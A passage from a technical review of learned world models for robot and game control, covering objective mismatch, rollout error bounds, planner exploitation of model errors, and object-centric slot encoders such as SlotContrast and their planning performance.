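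These are worst cases, and many prediction errors do no harm. But low prediction error alone guarantees little about control, and better proofs won't change that. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from changing the model's training objective.

### Small objects and long rollouts

Background dominates a loss averaged over pixels, just as it dominates the image scores on PushT. Suppose a cube covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. If a model leaves out the cube, with a squared error of 1 on each of those pixels, the average error rises by only 0.004. A model that leaves out the cube but lowers the error everywhere else by slightly more than that gets a better score, even though it is useless for picking up the cube. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also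 says that a model with limited capacity may use it on the background because that reduces the error more reliably.

Slots should help here. If the loss averages over four slots and one of them holds the cube, the cube accounts for a quarter of the loss instead of 0.4%. But the encoder must first give the cube a slot, and if it learns by reconstructing pixels, the cube accounts for only 0.4% of the encoder's loss.

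Errors also grow over a rollout. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, studied predictors that work on frozen features, as DINO-WM does, and bounded their error after $H$ steps:

$$\epsilon^{(H)} \le \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the error of one step from a true state, and $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which the predictor can magnify a difference between two inputs. With $\delta = 0.01$ and six steps, the bound is 0.06 if $\Lambda = 1$, where errors add up, but 0.21 if $\Lambda = 1.5$ and 0.63 if $\Lambda = 2$. A predictor with twice the one-step error and $\Lambda = 1$ has a bound of 0.12, so a model with larger one-step error can have more accurate rollouts.

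Training a predictor on its own outputs, as SlotFormer does, prepares it for this. Terver and colleagues expect such training to lower $\Lambda$ but raise $\delta$. Planning success peaked when the training loss covered two steps in their simulated tasks and six steps on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings.

### Planners find the model's mistakes

A search compares thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. Some plans get a low cost because they are good, and others because the model errs in their favour. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan as

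$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the distance between the goal and the state that the plan really reaches. If all $N$ plans are equally good in reality, the planner picks the one with the most flattering error. When the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. That is 3.4$\sigma$ for 300 plans and 4.3$\sigma$ for the 9,000 plans of a full CEM search. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. CEM adapts its samples as it goes, so the formula is only a guide.

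To find out whether this happens in practice, Jia and colleagues built tasks with a known solution, usually an excerpt from a recorded demonstration. Whenever CEM failed, they compared the predicted cost of the known solution with the predicted costs of the plans CEM had tried. If the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all of them, the model had ranked it correctly and the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model had ranked some plan that CEM tried at least as highly as a real solution. They tested DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, the improved model of Terver and colleagues.

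| Task and model | CEM failures | Search missed a solution the model preferred | Model ranked a tried plan at least as highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 | 67 |

In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the goal cost itself was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images that the robot actually reached, a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes, this fell to 54%, close to chance. In one door task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open the door, but the door stayed half open. Terver and colleagues saw the same problem in a task where a robot arm had to move an object between bins. In the decoded rollout the gripper lifted the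 object, but in the simulator the gripper moved to the target empty.

More search did not help DINO-WM on Metaworld. When CEM drew four times as many samples per round, it found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. On PushT, the same increase raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70. JEPA-WM, however, gained 7 successes on Metaworld and 2 on PushT.

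On PushT and Wall, a better predictor would have prevented few failures, because most came from the search. This holds only while the predictor is good. When Jia and colleagues degraded DINO-WM on PushT by rounding its predictor to 4 bits, the share of failures due to the model's ranking rose from 22% to 91%. The evidence is also limited because every environment was simulated and each diagnosis depends on the particular solution used as a reference.

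A planner can also fail because its goal cost is poor. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers usually write this cost by hand after training the model.

### Actions that the data do not contain

A model learns the effects of the actions in its training data, but a planner can choose other actions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also presents a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this. It replaces the worst-case model error with the average error on the data, but adds a term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. A planner has to depart from that policy to improve on it.

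Terver and colleagues compared two ways of feeding actions to the predictor: attaching the action to every image patch, or adding it as one separate vector. On Wall, both versions had identical training and validation losses over rollouts, but planning with the separate vector sometimes produced extremely large actions and succeeded significantly less often. They could not establish why.

A predictor can do well on recordings while making little use of the action, by assuming that most objects will continue what they were doing, which is true in many videos. The object-centric model *Causal-JEPA* discourages this shortcut by hiding objects during training.

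### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict, the agent is meant to earn reward, and nothing in the usual training procedure connects the two. Their experiments used small simulated control problems without images, such as cartpole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, and half-cheetah, where a two-legged figure must run.

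"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the likelihood of one-step predictions from 1,000 trained cartpole models and 2,400 trained half-cheetah models with the reward that a CEM planner earned using each model. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert controllers tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole range of states. For the probabilistic models on cartpole, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest validation error, so the usual rule of stopping at the lowest error would have missed the model that earned the most reward.

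Lambert and colleagues also deliberately built a model that predicts well but controls badly. They took a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, and the reward of 98 comes from only five trials.

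They gave more weight in the loss to states near the best trajectory. This reduced the data needed on cartpole, but the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Others looked for ways to train the model for control. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. By 2023 there were enough such methods that Wei, Lambert and colleagues presented a taxonomy of them in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

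### Getting only the value right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model has to get right. Their answer uses the Bellman operator, the update with which many algorithms compute the value of a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big].$$

The Bellman update revises an estimate $v$ of how good each state is, using the reward and the next state $S'$. Two models are value equivalent if this update gives the same result in both for every policy in a given set and every function $v$ in another given set. A model can predict a block's shadow wrongly and still be value equivalent to the real environment, provided that neither the reward nor any of the functions depends on shadows.

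Value equivalence can be a much weaker requirement than full accuracy. With 100 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a complete transition model has $100 \times 4 \times 99 = 39{,}600$ free probabilities. Value equivalence for 4 policies and 5 functions imposes $100 \times 4 \times 5 = 2{,}000$ equations on them. Grimm and colleagues proved that enlarging either set narrows the choice of models until only the true one is left. They also proved that maximum likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. The model that drops the cube to improve its background is an informal example of this failure.

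The principle suits training in imagination, where the reward is known, better than planning towards goal images. A planner that must reach any goal needs a model that is accurate for a very large set of functions, which removes most of the benefit.

### Closed-loop tests of general world models

An open-loop test compares predicted futures with real ones, while a closed-loop test lets an agent act on the predictions, observe the result and plan again. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes closed-loop tests as closer to what robots need, because small modelling errors can accumulate and make control fail.

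*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of image and video generators in closed loop. In each test, a base policy proposes several plans, the generator produces a video of each, and a scoring step picks one. The table gives results with a vision-language model as the base policy, as answer scores for question answering and success rates for the other tasks.

| Task | No world model | Best generator as released | Best after training on action data |
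|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3 | 64.8 | 62.6 |
| Navigating to the place in a photo | 35.4 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Answering questions about a building | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Robot manipulation | 44.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The gain is smallest on manipulation, where objects have to move, at two percentage points, or 4 episodes out of 200. A weaker base policy gained much more, rising from 24.0% to 44.7% with a generator trained on action data.

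Zhang and colleagues report that visual quality, which they measured with networks trained on human preferences, did not guarantee success. On the recognition task, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0% after training on action data, while one with 14 billion parameters and no such training reached 58.3%. Success was associated with controllability, meaning how well the video matched the commanded actions. They calculated controllability as 1 minus the LPIPS distance between predicted and real images, which is a measure of prediction accuracy. Their result therefore supports the view that accurate video of the effects of actions, as distinct from attractive video, helps. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited gains on measures specific to robots.

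Terver and colleagues made a stricter comparison by changing the predictor and the planner separately. They trained each model three times and averaged its success over the last ten rounds of training. Nevergrad is a software library that chooses its own search method.

| Task | Model | CEM | Nevergrad | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 78.8% | 35.4% | 1.1% |
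| Metaworld, reaching | DINO-WM | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.2% |
| Metaworld, reaching | JEPA-WM | 58.2% | 29.3% | 55.3% |

On Wall, the better model scores 15 points higher than the other with CEM, but its score falls by 78 points when gradient descent replaces CEM. On the reaching task, which model scores higher depends on the planner, although scores varied by 8 to 10 points between rounds of training, so the reversal may be noise. Terver and colleagues also looked for a proxy for success. The best was the prediction error on visual features, which is measured in the same space as the planner's goal cost. It tracked success more closely on the easy Wall task.

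### Dyn-O: an object-centric model without a control test

In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an object-centric world model on pixels from Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. The model splits each object's features into a part that matters for the dynamics and a part that does not, so users can vary each separately to generate more diverse imagined futures. Its rollouts were more accurate than DreamerV3's.

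That comparison doesn't test policy training, which is DreamerV3's purpose. Wang and colleagues give no game scores in the summary of their results. Nazirjonov and colleagues confirm that the tests on held-out levels measured only the visual fidelity of the rollouts, not returns or planning. Dyn-O might give better control than DreamerV3, but testing this would require training the same kind of policy inside both models and comparing the scores. Ferraro and colleagues made a similar comparison with the particle model DLPWM, which predicted well but produced worse policies than DreamerV3.

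## Following the same object through time, and whether it improves planning

A slot planner's goal cost makes sense only if the same slot holds the same block in the prediction and in the goal image. Researchers call the underlying problem temporal object discovery, which means finding the objects in a video without labels and keeping each one in the same slot from frame to frame.

A model can outline the objects in each frame without keeping each object in the same slot over time. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared SlotContrast, a leading video model, with a model that finds the slots afresh in every frame. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is like FG-ARI but also counts the background, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On real YouTube videos, SlotContrast scored 41.9 and the frame-by-frame model 41.7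 when each frame was scored separately. Over whole videos, they scored 32.1 and 12.1 respectively. The frame-by-frame model's score fell much further because the same object landed in a different slot from one frame to the next.

### SAVi, VideoSAUR and SlotContrast

SAVi, the video version of Slot Attention that SlotFormer builds on, links frames by passing the slots along. Two networks alternate:

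$$S_t = C(h_t, \tilde S_t), \qquad \tilde S_{t+1} = P(S_t).$$

Here $h_t$ denotes the image features of frame $t$. The corrector $C$ is Slot Attention started from the slots $\tilde S_t$ instead of random draws. The predictor $P$ is a small transformer that adjusts the slots before the next frame arrives. A slot that represented the block in one frame starts the next frame with a description of the block, so it scores highest on the block's regions and usually keeps them.

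SlotContrast follows objects through a video mostly by passing slots from each frame to the next. When Li and colleagues removed its predictor and gave each frame the previous frame's unchanged slots, FG-ARI over whole YouTube videos was 36.6, against 36.3 with the predictor. They conclude that keeping an object's identity is a matching problem, not a prediction problem. This holds for recorded video, but a planner has no next frame to match against, so it still needs a predictor that takes actions as input.

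SAVi learns by reconstructing pixels, an approach that worked mainly on simple scenes. On MOVi-C, a set of rendered videos with up to 11 textured everyday objects, it scored only 22.2 FG-ARI. Later methods reconstruct the features of a frozen pretrained network such as DINOv2, so the slots don't have to encode every detail of texture.

VideoSAUR adds a motion prediction task. Comparing one patch's features with those of all the patches in a later frame gives a map of where the patch's content probably moved, and VideoSAUR learns to predict this map from the slots. Patches that move together have similar maps, so one slot can describe them all efficiently. VideoSAUR scored 64.8 on MOVi-C. But nothing in its training forces a slot to stay with the same object, and in longer videos with occlusions, slots sometimes switch objects.

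SlotContrast makes staying with the object part of the training loss. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, combined feature reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which rewards a slot for resembling itself in the next frame more than it resembles any other slot:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\; s_t^i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\; s_t^k)/\tau}}.$$

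The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose there are four slots, and slot $i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to itself in the next frame and 0.5 to each of the others. The fraction is then 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If one of the other slots also reaches 0.9, the fraction falls to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.71. Training therefore pushes apart any two slots that could be mistaken for each other in a later frame.

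In the full method, the sum covers every slot of every video in the training batch. With 64 videos of 11 slots each, there are 704 candidates, one of which is correct. Other videos are included to prevent a shortcut. SlotContrast starts every video from the same learned set of slot vectors, so if the loss compared only the slots within one video, the model could satisfy it by making those starting vectors very different from one another, whatever the video showed. Slot 3 of another video starts from the same vector as slot 3 of this one, so the model can distinguish them only by the content of the videos.

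| Training loss (FG-ARI over whole videos) | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reconstruction only | 49.7 | 79.8 | 35.3 |
| Plus contrast within each video | 54.8 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| Plus contrast across the batch | 69.3 | 82.9 | 38.0 |

MOVi-E has up to 23 objects and a moving camera, and YouTube-VIS consists of real videos. The contrastive loss adds almost 20 points on MOVi-C but fewer than 3 on real video. The learned starting vectors also help, since SlotContrast scored 62.9 on MOVi-C with random ones.

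### How slots lose their objects

Slots often split an object. A model that has all its slots from the start of training uses all of them to lower its reconstruction error, so one car may take up two. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) counted the slots that lay mostly inside each object on YouTube-VIS, leaving out objects that no slot had found. SlotContrast averaged 1.38 slots per object. The paper's own method, SlotCurri, starts training with two slots and adds more where the reconstruction error is highest, and it averaged 1.26. A split object is awkward for a planner because the predictor has to predict consistent motion for both halves and the goal cost counts the object twice.

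The opposite failure is a slot that merges several objects. DINOv2's features mostly encode what kind of thing a patch shows, so two dogs have similar features. Manasyan and colleagues pass the features through a small trained network that makes individual objects easier to tell apart, which raised FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS from 33.7 to 38.0. SlotContrast still sometimes assigns different people in a video to the same slot.

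Fixing the number of slots in advance causes some of these errors. Models usually use 15 slots on MOVi-E, where scenes have up to 23 objects, so in the fullest scenes some objects must share a slot or go without one. When there are too many slots, the extra ones tend to split objects or the background. SlotContrast leaves some of its extra slots empty, and on MOVi-C its number of active slots roughly follows the true number of objects, plus two or three for the background. When its contrastive loss compared slots only within each video, the model sometimes left too many empty.

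Real videos are still hard even before anything moves out of sight. Moon and colleagues measured the share of true objects in YouTube-VIS that had at least one slot whose mask overlapped them by half or more. It was 24.9% for SlotContrast and 30.3% for SlotCurri. Better tracking alone would not solve this problem. When Manasyan and colleagues used SAM2, a tracker trained on a large set of labelled videos, to follow the objects that SlotContrast found in the first frame, FG-ARI rose only from 38.0 to 46.3.

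Slot Attention has trouble with hidden objects because it updates each slot with a weighted average of image features, and the weights always add up to one. For example, a slot may represent a ball. While the ball is in view, the slot gets most of the attention from the ball's regions, so the average describes the ball. When the ball rolls behind a box, the slot gets only a few percent of the attention from any region, but dividing by the total scales these small weights back up to sum to one. The slot then receives as strong an update as before, computed from whatever now occupies the ball's old place, and it gradually comes to represent the box.

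*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the attention before the division. If the attention a slot receives falls far below its earlier maximum, iSEE treats the object as hidden and stops updating the slot's appearance. Each slot stores appearance and position separately, so the estimated position can keep moving while the appearance stays fixed. When something matching the stored appearance shows up, the slot resumes updating. On LA-CATER, a set of rendered scenes in which cones cover an object and may carry it away, reappearing objects returned to their own slot after 86% of occlusions with iSEE, compared with 32% with SlotContrast. In an earlier, smaller test by Manasyan and colleagues on 60 MOVi-C clips, mBO for objects that disappeared and came back was 21% with their contrastive loss and 16% without it.

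How much it matters to follow the same object through time depends on the task. In PushT, the camera looks down on a flat surface, and the pusher and the block don't hide each other. In OGBench-Cube, the gripper closes around the cube, but Nazirjonov and colleagues found that SlotContrast kept the cube in its own slot through the grasp.

Latent particles avoid some of this. In LPWM (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Particle World Models*), each particle belongs to a fixed patch of the image, so the list of particles keeps its order without tracking. But the same particle may represent different objects over time, and in an earlier particle model, DDLP, two objects sometimes shared one particle.

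### Current scores on video

Several groups have built on SlotContrast, producing methods such as SlotCurri and Synergistic Representation Learning (SRL). Seong, Moon and Heo (2026) introduced SRL in *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles*. A slot model's encoder produces attention masks that are sharp but noisy, while its decoder produces masks that are smooth but blurred. SRL trains each set of masks to correct the other. The scores below cover whole videos, so they measure both how well a model separates objects and how well it follows them.

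| Method | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO | YouTube-VIS FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi | 22.2 | 13.6 | 42.8 | 16.0 | – | – |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 | 38.9 | 73.9 | 35.6 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| SlotContrast | 69.3 | 32.7 | 82.9 | 29.2 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| SRL | 74.3 | 34.5 | 81.9 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 35.6 |
| SlotCurri | 77.6 | 32.8 | 83.7 | 28.9 | 44.8 | 35.5 |

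FG-ARI has improved steadily, but VideoSAUR still has the best mBO on the rendered videos, meaning its masks fit the objects most tightly. Seong and colleagues attribute this to VideoSAUR's motion task, which suits rigid objects that only slide, fall and turn.

The highest scores on YouTube-VIS come from a different approach and do not belong in the same table. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.5 FG-ARI and 62.8 mBO. It gives SlotContrast an FG-ARI of 48.8, compared with 38.0 in the SlotContrast paper and 36.2 when Seong and colleagues retrained it. A method's score can therefore differ by more than 12 points depending on who runs and evaluates it, which is larger than most differences between methods in the table.

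Sabri and colleagues train on single images and change the decoder. An ordinary slot decoder receives only the slots, so the slots must record where each object is. Theirs also receives image features that contain the position, so their slots describe what an object is and leave out where it is. They froze the slots from a video's first frame and used them for the next 36 frames. Mean best overlap (mBO) fell by 1.4% with their decoder, and by 14.7% and 19.5% with two ordinary decoders.

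Slots that stay the same as an object moves are good for tracking but possibly very bad as a state for planning. If the block's slot is the same wherever the block lies, the distance between the predicted slot and the goal slot is close to zero for every plan, so the planner has nothing to minimise. Sabri and colleagues did not test planning, but their result means that high FG-ARI and mBO scores on video are not enough to show that slots are suitable for control, because these metrics measure the masks and not the contents of the slot vectors.

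SlotContrast has a milder version of the same conflict, because its contrastive loss pulls a slot towards its previous value even when the object has moved. Paudel and colleagues apply this loss only to the appearance part of the slot. Nazirjonov and colleagues, who needed slots for planning, reduced the loss weight from the 0.5 or 1 used in SlotContrast to 0.01 on PushT and 0.001 on OGBench-Cube. They give no reason, but a weaker pull makes it easier for the slots to encode movement.

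Better slots improve prediction of future frames, at least on some videos. Manasyan and colleagues, and later Seong and colleagues, froze their encoders, trained SlotFormer on the resulting slots and compared the predicted frames' masks with the true masks. On MOVi-C, FG-ARI was 50.7 for encoders trained only on reconstruction, 63.8 for SlotContrast and 68.9 for SRL. On MOVi-E, all three scored between 70.4 and 70.6. Some of the gain on MOVi-C must come from starting each rollout with better masks, and none of these tests involved actions.

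### Why a planner needs the slots in order

The effect of a swapped order on the goal cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that each slot holds a single number, its object's position along a line. The pusher is at 1 and the block at 0, and the goal image shows exactly this scene. Nothing needs to move. But the encoder lists the pusher first in the current image and the block first in the goal image, so the planner compares $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$:

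$$J = (1-0)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2.$$

A plan that made the pusher and the block trade places would have a cost of 0, so the planner would rank it above standing still. Because the swapped order changes which plan has the lowest cost, even CEM would choose the wrong one.

Hungarian matching removes the dependence on order by using the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total:

$$J = \min_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big\| \hat s^{\,j} - s_g^{\,\pi(j)} \big\|^2,$$

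where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways to reorder the goal slots. In the example there are two pairings. Keeping the order costs 2, and pairing the first predicted slot with the second goal slot, and the second with the first, costs $(1-1)^2 + (0-0)^2 = 0$.

With more slots, picking the nearest partner for each one in turn is not enough. Take these squared distances:

| Predicted slot | Goal slot 1 | Goal slot 2 | Goal slot 3 |
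|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Block | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Table | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Matching the pusher to its nearest goal slot, slot 1, leaves goal slot 2 for the block, and the total is $1 + 5 + 1 = 7$. The best pairing matches the pusher to goal slot 2 and the block to goal slot 1, for a total of 4. To find it, the Hungarian algorithm first subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row, then does the same for each column. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and leave the best pairing unchanged. Here they leave zeros for the pusher in columns 1 and 2, for the block in column 1 and for the table in column 3. Choosing exactly one zero in every row and column gives the best pairing. When the zeros do not allow such a choice, further rounds of subtraction create more.

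Trying every pairing would take 24 sums for 4 slots and almost 40 million for 11, while the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows only with the cube of the number of slots. Matching takes little compute for the small numbers of slots in these tasks, but a CEM search with 30 rounds of 300 plans has to repeat it for each of its 9,000 plans.

Matching can also lose information about which object is which. If the task were to make the pusher and the block trade places, the matched cost in the one-number example would be 0 from the start, and the planner would do nothing. Real slots also describe appearance, which normally prevents this, but how well it does so depends on how well the slots capture the differences between the objects. Matching also can't repair a slot that holds half a block or two blocks at once.

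With SlotContrast, a planner can compare predicted slots with goal slots without matching them first. Nazirjonov and colleagues compare slot 1 with slot 1 and slot 2 with slot 2, reasoning that the slots keep their identity over time. But the goal image is not the next frame of the same video, so the learned starting vectors probably matter too. Slot 2 starts from the same vector in every scene, so in a task with a fixed set of objects it can learn to represent the block each time.

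### Varying slot quality with the planner fixed

Researchers choose slot encoders by FG-ARI and mBO, assuming that cleaner masks make a better world model. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether this holds for planning. They trained SlotContrast on videos of the task, using DINOv3 features, and saved the encoder at several points in training. Object separation improves from poor in the early checkpoints to good in the late ones. For each checkpoint, they trained a new world model with the same predictor architecture and planned with the same CEM settings, so only the slots differed. They used four 128-dimensional slots on PushT and three on OGBench-Cube.

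On PushT, success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. The gains levelled off at the highest slot quality. The finished model, SlotContrast-WM, succeeded in 84.7% of episodes, compared with 2% for a random policy. This fits what Yoon and colleagues suggested about policies without a world model.

On PushT, slots from another encoder, VideoSAUR, divide the image into patches that ignore the objects' outlines, fragmenting the T-block and mixing it with the background. A world model with the same predictor still succeeded in 74.7% of episodes using these slots. Each success rate comes from three random seeds with 50 goals each, so the 10-point gap between encoders amounts to 15 episodes out of 150. The difference is probably real, but it is small given how visibly the slots fail. With masked slots and proprioception (measurements of the agent's own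 body) added to the training, the VideoSAUR model reached 85.3%.

On OGBench-Cube, success levelled off early in the sweep. The slot scores were high from the start because the large robot arm dominates them and is easy to separate. Differences are also harder to detect on this task because SlotContrast-WM's success rate of 72.7% was only 25 points above that of a random policy, compared with 83 points on PushT.

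By these rates, slot-based models do no better than other world models on familiar scenes. LeWM's 84.7% on PushT is at least as high, and DINO-WM's 86.0% on OGBench-Cube is higher. The runs come from different groups, so small differences mean little, but any advantage of object-centric models would have to appear somewhere other than success rates on familiar scenes.

### Changed colours, backgrounds and shapes

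In theory, object-centric models should help most in unfamiliar scenes, and Nazirjonov and colleagues also tested this. They trained SlotContrast-WM, DINO-WM and LeWM on one version of each environment, then changed one factor at a time. On PushT they changed the colours of the pusher, block, goal marker and background, added a distracting object, enlarged or shrank the pusher and block by half, and replaced the T with an L, a square or a bar. On OGBench-Cube they changed the colours of the cube and arm, the size of the cube, the floor, the lighting and the camera angle.

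When objects on PushT changed colour, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rates, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for all three models, and worst for LeWM, whose single vector summarises the whole image. On OGBench-Cube, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under all the changes. LeWM handled changes to the cube and the arm, but a new background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to the 48% of a random policy.

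DINO-WM has no slots, yet it was nearly as robust as the slot model, SlotContrast-WM, on PushT and equally robust on OGBench-Cube. Both use a frozen encoder trained on a huge and varied collection of images, while LeWM, the fragile model, trained its encoder on videos of a single task. Nazirjonov and colleagues name the pretrained features as the apparent main source of robustness to changed appearance. The slot model's remaining lead on PushT could come from the slots or from newer features, since SlotContrast-WM used DINOv3 and DINO-WM the older DINOv2. Comparing patches and slots computed from the same network would settle this.

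All three models failed when an object's shape changed, and slots did not prevent this. A pushed square turns differently from a pushed T, and the training data contained only one block shape, so no model could learn how shape affects motion. A fairer test of object-centric models would train on several shapes and then combine them in new ways, or add more blocks. The closest test in this study adds a distracting object to PushT, but the four slots already hold the pusher, the block, the goal marker and the background, so none is left for the distractor.

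### What checkpoints of one encoder can show about cause

The sweep kept the predictor design and the planner the same, so the differences in success must come from the slots. But a correlation of 0.96 does not show that the masks are the part of the slots that causes these differences.

As an encoder trains, its masks improve, and so do many other properties. The slots may record positions more precisely, distances between slots may track real distances better, and the slots may become steadier from frame to frame. Any of these could raise planning success, and anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with success across the checkpoints. Even the training step number would probably correlate with success, though it doesn't cause it.

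The shape of the data also inflates the correlation. If success rises quickly and then levels off, the checkpoints fall into a poor group and a good group, and the gap between the groups produces most of the correlation. Suppose three early checkpoints had FG-ARI scores of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and success rates of 20%, 30% and 10%, and three late ones had scores of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 and success rates of 84%, 80% and 82%. The correlation over all six would be 0.97, although within each group it would be −0.5. FG-ARI could then be used to separate bad encoders from good ones, but it would be useless for choosing among the good ones. Nazirjonov and colleagues found something close to this at the top of their range.

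Results from different encoders further weaken the link between clean masks and good planning. VideoSAUR's poor masks lower its score by only 10 points, and GOLeWM, which learns objects and dynamics together, reaches high planning success with less distinct masks. So clean masks are not necessary for good planning on PushT. Within SlotContrast, they may only indicate that the vectors have come to describe the objects.

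The sweep cannot isolate the value of slot identity either, because video FG-ARI and mBO fall both when the outlines are wrong and when the slots swap objects. To separate the two, one could keep a good encoder, shuffle its slots between frames, which leaves every outline intact, and then plan with and without Hungarian matching. If success dropped without matching and recovered with it, the drop would come from the lost slot order alone. Comparing VideoSAUR with SlotContrast is a poor substitute for this test, because they differ in training loss, outlines and need for matching.

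## Learning a policy inside the model: SOLD, OC-STORM and STICA

A planner has to identify which slot holds the block, because it compares the slots one by one with those of a goal image. A policy trained in imagination learns from predicted reward instead of a goal image, and a suitable network can read the slots as an unordered set. Slot order therefore matters less, but the slots must contain whatever the reward depends on, even in situations the agent reaches only after it has learned to act well.

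Three systems train policies this way from camera images or game screens. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated robot arm to reach, push and pick up objects. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2026) introduces OC-STORM, which plays Atari games and fights bosses in the video game *Hollow Knight*. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, which steers simulated vehicles among obstacles. As in DreamerV3, all three train an actor and a critic on predicted rollouts, here 15 or 16 steps long. They differ in how they obtain object representations and how the policy uses them.

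| | SOLD | OC-STORM | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the objects | Slots pretrained on random behaviour, then trained further | Frozen segmentation network and a few annotated frames | Slots trained together with the world model |
| Vectors per image | 2 to 10 slots | 2 to 4 objects, plus one for the whole image | 5 slots, plus a fixed background |
| Input to the policy | Set of slots over many time steps | All vectors joined in a fixed order | Set of slots with a relevance weight for each |
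| Closest model without objects | Same system with an ordinary image encoder | STORM | TWM |

### Where the objects come from

Mosbach and colleagues first train SOLD's slot encoder, SAVi, on about a million frames of random arm movement. Random movement rarely lifts a block off the table, so few of these frames show a block in the air, where a successful policy will put it. When the encoder was frozen after this stage, the decoded block dissolved as the gripper raised it. In another example, a blue block merged with the blue parts of the arm. SOLD therefore keeps training the encoder on the agent's own experience as the policy improves, and the decoded blocks stay intact. Mosbach and colleagues give no success rates for a frozen encoder, so it is unclear how much the extra training helps the policy.

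OC-STORM addresses a different weakness of reconstruction. It extends STORM, a scene-centric model related to DreamerV3 that uses a transformer as its predictor. After training on *Hollow Knight*, STORM reproduced the background accurately but left out the player and the boss. Small objects contribute little to a pixel loss, and shrinking the image makes this worse. STORM and DreamerV3 reduce each frame to 64 by 64 pixels, so a ball that is 2 by 4 pixels on Atari's 160 by 210 screen covers about one pixel out of 4,096.

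In OC-STORM, a person chooses the objects by outlining them in 6 frames of an Atari game or 12 frames of a boss fight. Cutie, a video segmentation network trained on natural images, stores these outlines in memory and uses them to find the same objects in every new frame. For Atari, it works on an enlarged image of 320 by 420 pixels. For each object, it returns a vector of 2,048 numbers that summarises the image features inside the object's outline. The world model learns to reconstruct both the small image and these vectors, so the ball counts as much as a much larger object in the loss on the object vectors.

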